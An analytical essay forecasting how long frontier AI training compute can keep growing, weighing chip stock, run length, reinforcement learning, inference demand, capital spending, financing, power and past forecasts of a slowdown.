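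The figure of 186,000 chips may be too high. xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, which had 200,000 H100e in February 2025 according to Epoch AI, so the run would have needed 93% of the site. Epoch AI's separate estimate of 246 million H100-hours implies only 114,000 chips over 90 days, or 1.7% of the operating stock. Utilisation can't have been much lower than 35% unless the run lasted longer than 90 days, because at 15% the run would have needed 433,000 H100s, more than twice what Colossus 1 held.

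### Three ceilings

The table starts from a run share of 2.7% in early 2025 and assumes it grows 1.43× a year, based on annual growth of 5× in training compute, 2.5× in the stock and 1.4× in run length. The first two ceilings use the compute of OpenAI, the largest user at the end of 2025.

| Ceiling | Share of the world's operating compute | Years from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's research compute | 5.6% | 2.1 |
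| All of OpenAI's compute | 11% | 3.9 |
| A fifth of the world's compute | 20% | 5.6 |

A run could reach the first ceiling in spring 2027, but only if OpenAI stopped all its experiments while the run lasted. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. A developer might pause most of them for a month or two, but hardly for nine months. It can therefore devote a smaller share of its chips to a longer run.

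No developer had a fifth of the world's compute in 2025, so the third ceiling assumes one of them grows much faster than the industry. Smaller developers reach their limits sooner. For example, xAI had about 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so if Grok 4 used 186,000 of them, xAI could barely expand its next run without getting more chips.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how long a training run's share of the world's compute takes to reach one fifth, with one input changed at a time.

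| Change | Years from early 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Run share starts at 1.7% | 7.0 |
| Run share starts at 3.7% | 4.7 |
| Ceiling is 10% | 3.7 |
| Ceiling is 40% | 7.6 |
| Stock grows 2.3× a year | 4.6 |
| Stock grows 3× a year | 11.5 |
| Training compute grows 4× a year | 15.0 |
| Training compute grows 6× a year | 3.7 |

The growth rate of training compute matters most. Varying it across Epoch AI's 90% interval, 4× to 6× a year, changes the answer by more than 11 years. Doubling the ceiling or halving the starting share adds only one doubling time of the share, about 1.9 years here. Growth rates have a larger effect because the run share's annual growth factor is only slightly above 1, so a small change in either trend can greatly speed up the share's growth or stop it. If training compute grew 4× a year and the stock 3×, the run share would fall slightly each year as long as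 runs kept getting longer, and it would never reach a ceiling.

### The longest useful training run

Run length cannot keep growing 1.4× a year, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer that has a fixed budget and wants to finish a model by a certain date. It buys its chips and chooses its methods when the run starts. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computing, but the whole run then uses chips and methods that are a month older. In a short run the extra month is worth more than the month of progress, and in a long run it is worth less. The two balance when

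best length in years = 1 ÷ g

where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement in chips and methods combined.

With their 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues got 1.2 years, but their figure for training methods came from image-recognition models, and they suspected that it was too low. Epoch AI later assumed that better methods multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve by 3 each year, and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35× a year:

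g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

12 months ÷ 1.40 ≈ 8.6 months

The interval for this estimate is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate of progress in methods is uncertain. The best length is about 12 months if methods improve 2× a year, and under 6 months if they improve 6× a year.

A training run can last longer than the best length. By the same formula, a run of 6 or 12 months achieves about 94% as much as one of the best length, an 18-month run achieves 70%, and a two-year run achieves less than half. A developer that can't get more chips could therefore train for a year with little loss, but not for two years.

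In practice, developers often have no fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest model in any quarter will tend to come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length.

Developers can also add chips during a run by saving the model's state and resuming on a larger cluster. They then don't need to delay the start until they can afford more chips, so Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate. But the training method may stay much the same throughout the run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for a run that gains chips but keeps its original method. With the 2022 growth rates, it gave 10.2 months, less than the 1.2 years they had found for a fixed budget, because adding chips means more of the computing happens late in the run, when the method is already old.

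With Epoch AI's newer rates and budgets that grow 2.5× to 3.5× a year, the same formula gives between six and seven months. Adding chips is therefore no reason to expect runs much longer than nine months. Longer runs would be more plausible if developers can change methods partway through without starting again.

The argument doesn't cover a developer that rents chips and needs only a small share of those available. Such a developer would do best to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. This becomes harder as training runs take up a larger share of the world's compute.

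### When runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI projects that run length, growing 1.4× a year, will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so the growth in run length may already have ended. Without that growth, training compute would grow 3.6× a year, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. To sustain 5× a year while total compute grows 2.5×, a training run's share of total compute must double every year.

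If the run share grows 1.43× a year from early 2025 until May 2027 and 2× a year after that, it passes OpenAI's 11% in spring 2028. It passes a fifth of the world's compute in early 2029, instead of late 2030. If run length stops growing at the early end of Epoch AI's interval, the run share passes a fifth in spring 2028, and if it stops at the late end, in spring 2030.

Training runs may not have kept up with this path. The path implies a run share of about 4.9% in November 2026, or roughly 1.9 million H100e if installation takes three months. The largest single site, Colossus 2, had 1.5 million, so either some developer has trained across several sites on a very large scale, or the largest runs have fallen behind the 5× trend.

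### How developers could keep enlarging their runs

In 2025, Epoch AI judged that developers could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one to two years by devoting a larger fraction of their compute to training. It assumed that OpenAI's total compute was growing 2.2× a year. If the length of training runs stays fixed, the fraction of compute used for the largest run must grow by 5 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.3×, a year. Training GPT-4.5 probably used between 20% and 50% of OpenAI's chips, so that fraction could grow twofold to fivefold before reaching 100%. At 2.3× a year, this would take 0.8 to 2.0 years, which is close to Epoch AI's judgement.

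The 2.2× figure came from OpenAI's spending, but the company's compute, measured in H100e, grew about 4× a year. At that rate, the fraction needs to grow only 1.25× a year, so it can keep growing for three to seven years before reaching the same limit.

But a developer can grow 4× a year only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, unless the supply of chips speeds up. In Epoch AI's example of two leading developers with 20% of the world's compute, growth of 4× a year against the world's 3× raises their share 1.33× a year:

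time to double = log(2) ÷ log(1.33) ≈ 2.4 years

share after five years = 20% × 1.33⁵ ≈ 84%

The world's stock of AI compute grew only 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. If that rate continued and the two developers' compute still grew 4× a year, they would reach 80% of the total in just over three years.

Training compute can't outgrow the total for as long if other leading developers grow quickly too. The five largest developers had about 38% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and their share was growing about 1.4× a year. At that pace they would need every AI chip in the world before the end of 2028. Their growth will have to slow well before then, because much of the remaining capacity isn't available to them.

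OpenAI's plans imply a slight slowdown in the growth of its data-centre capacity. The company forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity would grow 2.5× a year from 2025, compared with about 3× a year before then.

### The same calculation for reinforcement learning

Compute for reinforcement learning grew even faster than total training compute, because developers started with so little of it. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that this tenfold increase almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. The total compute of the largest training runs limits how long this faster growth can last.

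OpenAI didn't disclose absolute figures, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek's comparable model R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The largest runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, about 170 times as much. Growth of 10× every four months is 1,000× a year. If total training compute grew 4× a year at the same time, the gap would shrink by a factor of 250 a year:

log(170) ÷ log(250) ≈ 0.93 years

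Epoch AI likewise expected reinforcement learning to catch up, perhaps within a year, and then to grow only as fast as overall training compute. According to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also claimed early that year that they couldn't keep scaling reinforcement learning at the same pace for more than one or two years, because they would reach their compute limits.

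Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total compute of a training run. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a run's compute, increasing it tenfold raises the run's total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase almost doubles the run's total, and the one after that makes it more than five times as large.

Reinforcement learning also needs more chips than pretraining for the same number of operations. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. If half of a run's operations are reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest are pretraining at 35%, average utilisation is 16% and the run needs 2.25 times as many chips as it would at 35% throughout. This shift would use up more than a year of headroom even if the run share were already doubling every year.

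Developers may reach other limits before they run out of chips. Reinforcement learning needs difficult problems with answers a computer can check, and developers may struggle to find or generate enough of them. It is also unclear how much training on mathematics and code improves a model at other work. Finding out which problems and rewards work may take many experiments, which use chips that could otherwise go to the final run.

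### Competition from inference

Chips that serve users are not available for training, so growing demand for AI can lower the maximum share of total compute that a single training run can use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the number of tokens AI companies process was growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4× a year.

To estimate that capacity, Epoch AI calculated how fast the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. At the end of 2025, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input. All providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second. If all requests were short, capacity would be four times what was needed, and demand would catch up in about 1.3 years. If all had 128,000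 tokens of input, there would already be a severe shortage.

This comparison is very rough. The 5 billion probably includes input tokens, which take less computing than output tokens, and the chips in the calculation supply only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models. Inference is also becoming more efficient, so processing ten times as many tokens takes less than ten times as much computing.

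Signs of a shortage became clearer in 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic began metering use during peak weekday hours. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI cut the research share of its compute spending from 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025, while Anthropic increased its research share. If the largest run can use only research chips, OpenAI's cut lowers the ceiling on that run by a third. This removes about seven months of headroom if the run's share of total compute doubles every year.

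Revenue from inference also pays for new chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it rent more capacity. If a developer's compute grows 4× in a year while the share used for research falls from 50% to 40%, its research compute still grows 3.2×. Strong demand for inference can therefore support larger training runs until the developer can no longer take chips from others, after which each chip added for inference leaves one fewer for research.

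Research itself uses more and more inference, as AI agents write code and run experiments. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace, about 4,000× a year, can't last long. But even when a developer reserves chips for research, this inference may compete with training runs for them.

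## Whether the total can grow faster, and what follows if it cannot

Once training runs can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI compute and have stopped getting longer, training compute can keep growing 5× a year only if the world's total does too. That would require spending on chips to rise much faster.

### Spending and performance per dollar

New capacity grows because companies spend more on chips and because each dollar buys more computing:

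growth of new capacity = growth of spending × growth of performance per dollar

Performance per dollar is growing 1.49× a year, so the 2.5× growth in new capacity implies that spending is growing about 1.7× a year. This matches company accounts, from which Epoch AI found that capital expenditure (capex, spending on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026. These five are a reasonable guide to the industry because their share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

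For new capacity to grow 5× a year, spending would have to grow about 3.4× a year (5 ÷ 1.49). The table starts from $730 billion, the middle of the range that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. The later figures are calculated from that starting point and are not forecasts.

| Growth of new capacity | Growth of spending needed | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
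| 2.5× | 1.7× | $0.73 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 4× | 2.7× | $0.73 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $5.3 trillion |
| 5× | 3.4× | $0.73 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $8.2 trillion |

Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's yearly output and 3% of US output. By that measure, $8.2 trillion is nearly 8% of world output, or a quarter of US output, and that sum covers only four companies.

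Capex pays for more than chips. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking, and 35% on data centres. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex. The table therefore assumes that the share of capex spent on AI chips stays constant. If that share rose from 50% to 60%, chip spending would get a one-time increase of a fifth, on top of any growth in capex.

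Chips are unlikely to improve fast enough for new capacity to grow 5× a year. With spending growing 1.7× a year, performance per dollar would have to triple annually. Over a longer period it has improved by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace spending would have to grow 3.8× a year.

The first year would be harder still, because the installed stock responds slowly to sales. The stock grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026, so about 62% of it was less than a year old. For the stock to grow 5× over the next year, chip makers would have to sell 6.5 times as much capacity as the year before, and buyers would have to spend 4.4 times as much.

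### Plans for 2026 and 2027

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the latest company reports. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January, their plans totaled about $640 billion.

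Other buyers have become large too. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis, lists planned spending of $92.5 billion for Oracle, $85.6 billion for SpaceX, and $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius, both of which rent out AI chips. All eight companies together plan to spend about $970 billion, although Oracle's figure covers a financial year that runs to May 2027.

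The four largest buyers have given only hints about their spending in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them. Colette Kress of Nvidia predicted in August that the five largest cloud companies would spend about $1.3 trillion, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026).

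Three outside forecasts cover different groups of companies, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals. Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026) reports the bank's estimates for all AI capex. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the average of analysts' forecasts for the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce for nine American and Chinese cloud companies. The last column shows each forecast's spending growth for 2027 multiplied by 1.49.

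| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Implied growth of new capacity in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 2.1× |
| Analysts' consensus (Vanguard) | $0.78 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 2.1× |
| TrendForce | $0.96 trillion | over $1.5 trillion | | about 2.4× |

None of these forecasts implies that new capacity will grow faster than it has since 2024. For 2028, UBS and the consensus imply growth of only about 1.6×.

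Such forecasts have recently been much too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If the consensus for 2027 is too low by the same proportion, spending will reach about $1.7 trillion and new capacity will grow 3.2×, which would be an acceleration but still far short of 5×.

Some of the extra money will also go to higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise the price of server racks. Higher prices slow the growth of performance per dollar, so the same budget buys less capacity than it otherwise would.

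### Paying for the chips

Large technology companies used to pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses generated. That cash has grown about 23% a year since 2023, while their capital expenditure (capex) has grown 70% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI extended both trends and found that the five hyperscalers' combined capex would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter.

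PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that the five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending. Epoch AI's trends had Alphabet's spending overtaking its operating cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's doing so around the third quarter of that year, so both got there early, although a fine and an inventory bill also lowered Alphabet's cash flow. The $230.4 billion is more than double the figure from a year earlier. That is a faster rise than Fitzgerald's 84%, probably because PYMNTS counts only cash payments and leaves out finance leases, which are long rentals that companies book much like purchases.

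If these companies could spend only the money their operations generate, and that money kept growing 23% a year, new capacity would grow about 1.8× a year. For it to grow faster, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* mentions that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

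Borrowing can fund data centres that cost several times an AI company's annual revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion data centre programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans to the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

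About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the debt Broadcom protects pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5%. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion in a similar way, and Google promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant defaults.

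Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers, which is reasonable for one developer but less so for a whole industry growing 3.4× a year. At that rate, the four largest buyers would need an extra $1.7 trillion in 2027, more than 30 times the loans in this example. Most lenders also relied on promises from Broadcom and Google, which become less valuable as the two companies make more of them.

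Executives at companies that rent out AI chips see money as a tighter constraint. The Information's introduction to a discussion with three of them describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's loans are consistent with that estimate, at up to $35 billion a gigawatt for chips and about $11 billion for buildings.

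Shareholders have become less patient. *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after its October results. It also describes slowing growth in online retail and advertising, which pay for much of the spending. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. Customers were more optimistic. None of the 180 technology executives at large US companies whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

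### Memory, power and buildings

Chip production limits how much compute companies can add, however much they spend. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and only three companies supply most of the world's. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (New Kerala, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the investment bank Jefferies described supply as constrained and the three suppliers' power to set prices as unprecedented. Manufacturers also have to join memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging, so a shortage of memory, processors or packaging capacity is enough to hold up finished chips.

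Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also expects memory to be a more serious bottleneck than power. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of his views, he argues that the United States can add 20 gigawatts (GW) of power a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades.

A rough calculation suggests that power could still be a problem. The industry added about 20 million H100e in the year to mid-2026. If all of it were as efficient as Nvidia's B300, it would need about 22 GW, including cooling and other equipment. Record computing capacity at the largest sites has doubled every seven months. Their record power has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so their computing per watt has grown about 1.4× a year. At that rate of improvement, the next year's chips would need almost 40 GW if new capacity grew 2.5×, and almost 80 GW if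 it grew 5×. About 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022. At that share, the US would need about 28 GW or 55 GW, both more than Patel's 20 GW.

Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so a site due to open at the end of 2028 has to be under construction by late 2026. Extra money in 2027 could fill existing sites faster or pay for smaller ones, but most new gigawatt sites would open in 2029 or later. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft has already lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, although The Business Times describes the plan as unchanged.

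Buyers try to get around these limits by ordering years ahead. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capex for the year. The commitments cover several years and include energy and inventory, so they can't be read as a budget for chips.

### Why larger projects take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that construction times would slow the growth of compute even if the money were available. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to scale up in steps of about ten times and look at the returns before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last because it needs more preparation. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a very large order may require a new chip factory (a fab).

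| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

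From the second row to the last, investment grows about 1,700-fold, or a little over three tenfold steps, and the lead time rises by about four years. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in investment adds around a year to the lead time. It applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. The delay is five years because Epoch AI lets the added lead times accumulate. One extra year per tenfold increase would delay the cluster by only about two years, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps.

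The size of the effect is uncertain, even by Epoch AI's own estimates. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI gives eight months instead of a year for each tenfold increase, and considers four months plausible.

Some projects have moved much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Developers can also save time by applying for permits before they have funding, and by building a large site in stages so that the first buildings open early. Gigawatt sites now take about the time at the low end of Epoch AI's range, which suggests that the wait has not grown much as more companies have built such sites.

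Anthropic's loans are a problem for a different step of the argument, because investors lent for a huge expansion before they had seen the revenue that was supposed to justify it. OpenAI hasn't waited for the revenue either. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. But lead times matter more for the world's total than for any one developer, because a developer can rent sites that others have already built, while the world can't get more chips than its fabs produce.

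### Whether AI could pay for faster growth

Epoch AI expects frontier developers to slow down within a few years, take over most of the industry's compute, or both. Once their growth matches that of the total, sustaining 4× a year would require capex to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. On its dashboard, Epoch AI is more optimistic and writes that the trends in compute, costs and data-centre size appear "set to continue through 2030".

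Vladimir Nesov reaches a similar conclusion about money in an essay from the forum LessWrong, read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular). He thinks funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, and repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050. If he is measuring growth in orders of magnitude per year, 5× a year would fall to between 1.5× and 1.7×, about what better chips provide when spending is flat.

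The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for another reason. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in AI progress, not in the supply of chips. Ord (2025) argued in *How well does RL scale?* that reinforcement learning is surprisingly inefficient at turning extra compute into better models. Most of its gains come from teaching models to think for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. If he is right, developers will get less from each increase in training compute, and investors will have less reason to pay for the next one.

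The case for faster growth depends on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. According to UBS, Google's cloud revenue grew 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and growth also sped up at Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses. If AI earns enough, investors could keep funding larger projects even if the hyperscalers have little cash left.

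Cloud companies expect slower growth. Amazon, which insists it can fund its plans, believes its cloud revenue can grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. That is very fast for a business of its size, but slower than the 70% growth in capex and far below the 240% that 5× growth would require. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast enough, but it is still small compared with the industry's spending.

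Automation could make total compute grow faster. If AI systems did a large part of the economy's work, the income could pay for much more compute, and Epoch AI suggests that robots and better planning might shorten construction. In an economic model called GATE, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI calls this result dubious, partly because the model doesn't explicitly include construction delays. For automation to prevent a slowdown in training growth, AI would have to transform the economy before the headroom runs out.

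Developments that would make UBS reconsider its forecasts include a marked slowdown in AI developers' revenue, idle cloud capacity, and falling AI prices that fail to attract enough new use. Another is better algorithms that sharply reduce the need for compute, in which case slower growth in compute would not mean slower progress.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

When a developer's compute grows more slowly, the developer has to run fewer or smaller experiments. Researchers use experiments to find better training methods, so a shortage of compute can slow progress in algorithms as well as the growth of final runs. A developer could cut experiments to free compute for its largest runs, but its later models would then benefit from fewer new ideas.

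*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long such a slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

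In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find as the field advances. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of algorithms also settles into steady growth, at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute. Slower growth in compute therefore reduces both sources of progress:

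future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute ÷ past growth of compute)

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly factor. Suppose a developer's research compute had been growing 4× a year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's total compute, and then slowed to the industry's 2.5×. The logarithm of 2.5 is 66% of the logarithm of 4, so the time horizon would double every 10.6 months instead of every 7.

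Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models. Each family comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. If the model is right, the time horizon should rise by the same proportion whenever training compute doubles. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

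The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which its compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins.

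These dates assume that OpenAI follows its 2025 plans, which its later growth may have exceeded, and that the time horizon doubles every seven months. If the time horizon has been growing faster, both the original and the delayed dates would be earlier. The proportional relationship between compute and progress is the more useful result, but it assumes that compute, not the number or ability of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference if their number and the compute for experiments grow at similar rates. If AI systems greatly increased the amount of research that developers could do with the same chips, the delays could be much shorter.

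Algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have multiplied what a given amount of compute can achieve by about 3.5 each year. If that rate fell to 2× a year while training compute grew 2.5× a year, the combined gain would still be fivefold each year. Making models more efficient to run can also free up chips for research. Meta, for example, expects to make its AI model Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year.

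The supply of compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the stock grows 2.6× in 2026, and spending follows UBS's forecast through 2028 and then stays flat. If performance per dollar still grows 1.49× a year, the stock would grow about 2.3× in 2027, 1.9× in 2028, 1.7× in 2029 and 1.6× in 2030. The world would have about 12 times as much AI compute at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, compared with 39 times as much if the stock grew a steady 2.5× a year. The true increase would be somewhat smaller, because retired chips matter more when the stock grows slowly.

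## How earlier forecasts of a slowdown turned out

Since at least 2018, forecasters have been calculating how long training compute can keep growing. They estimate how fast it is growing, choose a limit and work out when growth will hit that limit. Some of the dates they gave have passed.

### The trend of 2018

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", used 15 well-known models to estimate how fast training compute was growing. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly 10× a year.

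OpenAI thought the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing 10× a year for several more years, mainly because companies could devote many more chips to training. Most computing for neural networks went to inference, so companies could switch those chips to training or afford to buy many more. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI described the absolute limits as far away. But at 10× a year, and with constant prices, a run on $5 million of hardware would grow to need the whole $1 trillion in just over five years.

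Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made a similar calculation with the amounts that companies and governments might spend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest projects would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years:

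years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ current cost)

Carey set the spending limit for a private company at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. A company could then keep up with the trend for roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of the country's yearly output, and keep up for five to six years. If specialised chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last about ten years at most. A small mistake in his formula overstates how long each tenfold rise takes. With the correct range of 1.05 to 1.28 years, the company and the government would reach their limits three to six months earlier.

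The 10× trend ended long before it reached either limit. GPT-3, from 2020, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). That was only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the old pace would have led to several hundred times as much. GPT-3 cost perhaps $4.6 million to train, less than a thousandth of Carey's limit for companies, so a lack of money doesn't explain why the trend stopped. Carey wasn't wrong, though, because he had called his dates upper bounds and warned that the trend might stop sooner.

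OpenAI's Greg Brockman had been more confident. In 2018 he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology, which would have meant a 100,000-fold increase. GPT-4 came out more than five years after AlphaGo Zero and used about 120 times as much compute, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

OpenAI was right that training compute had a lot of room to grow, but it overestimated the growth rate. Training compute kept growing 4× to 5× a year, and in 2025 the largest known run still used only a few percent of the world's AI chips.

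### The slowdown expected in 2022

In *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) concluded that the 3.4-month doubling could last a few more years at most and might already have ended. They cited the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making many chips work together.

The cost estimate was based on the rental price of Google's TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021, about $13 billion (as much as the search for the Higgs boson) by May 2023, and more than the yearly output of the United States by June 2026. Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US output only 11 months later, in May 2027.

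To estimate the supply of chips, Lohn and Musser started from the 123 million graphics chips that all makers shipped in one quarter of 2021. They put Nvidia's share at about 75 million a year. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so they assumed that 37% of its chips, or 28 million a year, went there. Adding other makers brought the total to about 35 million a year. On the old trend, a training run finishing at the end of 2025 would need all of these chips for three years.

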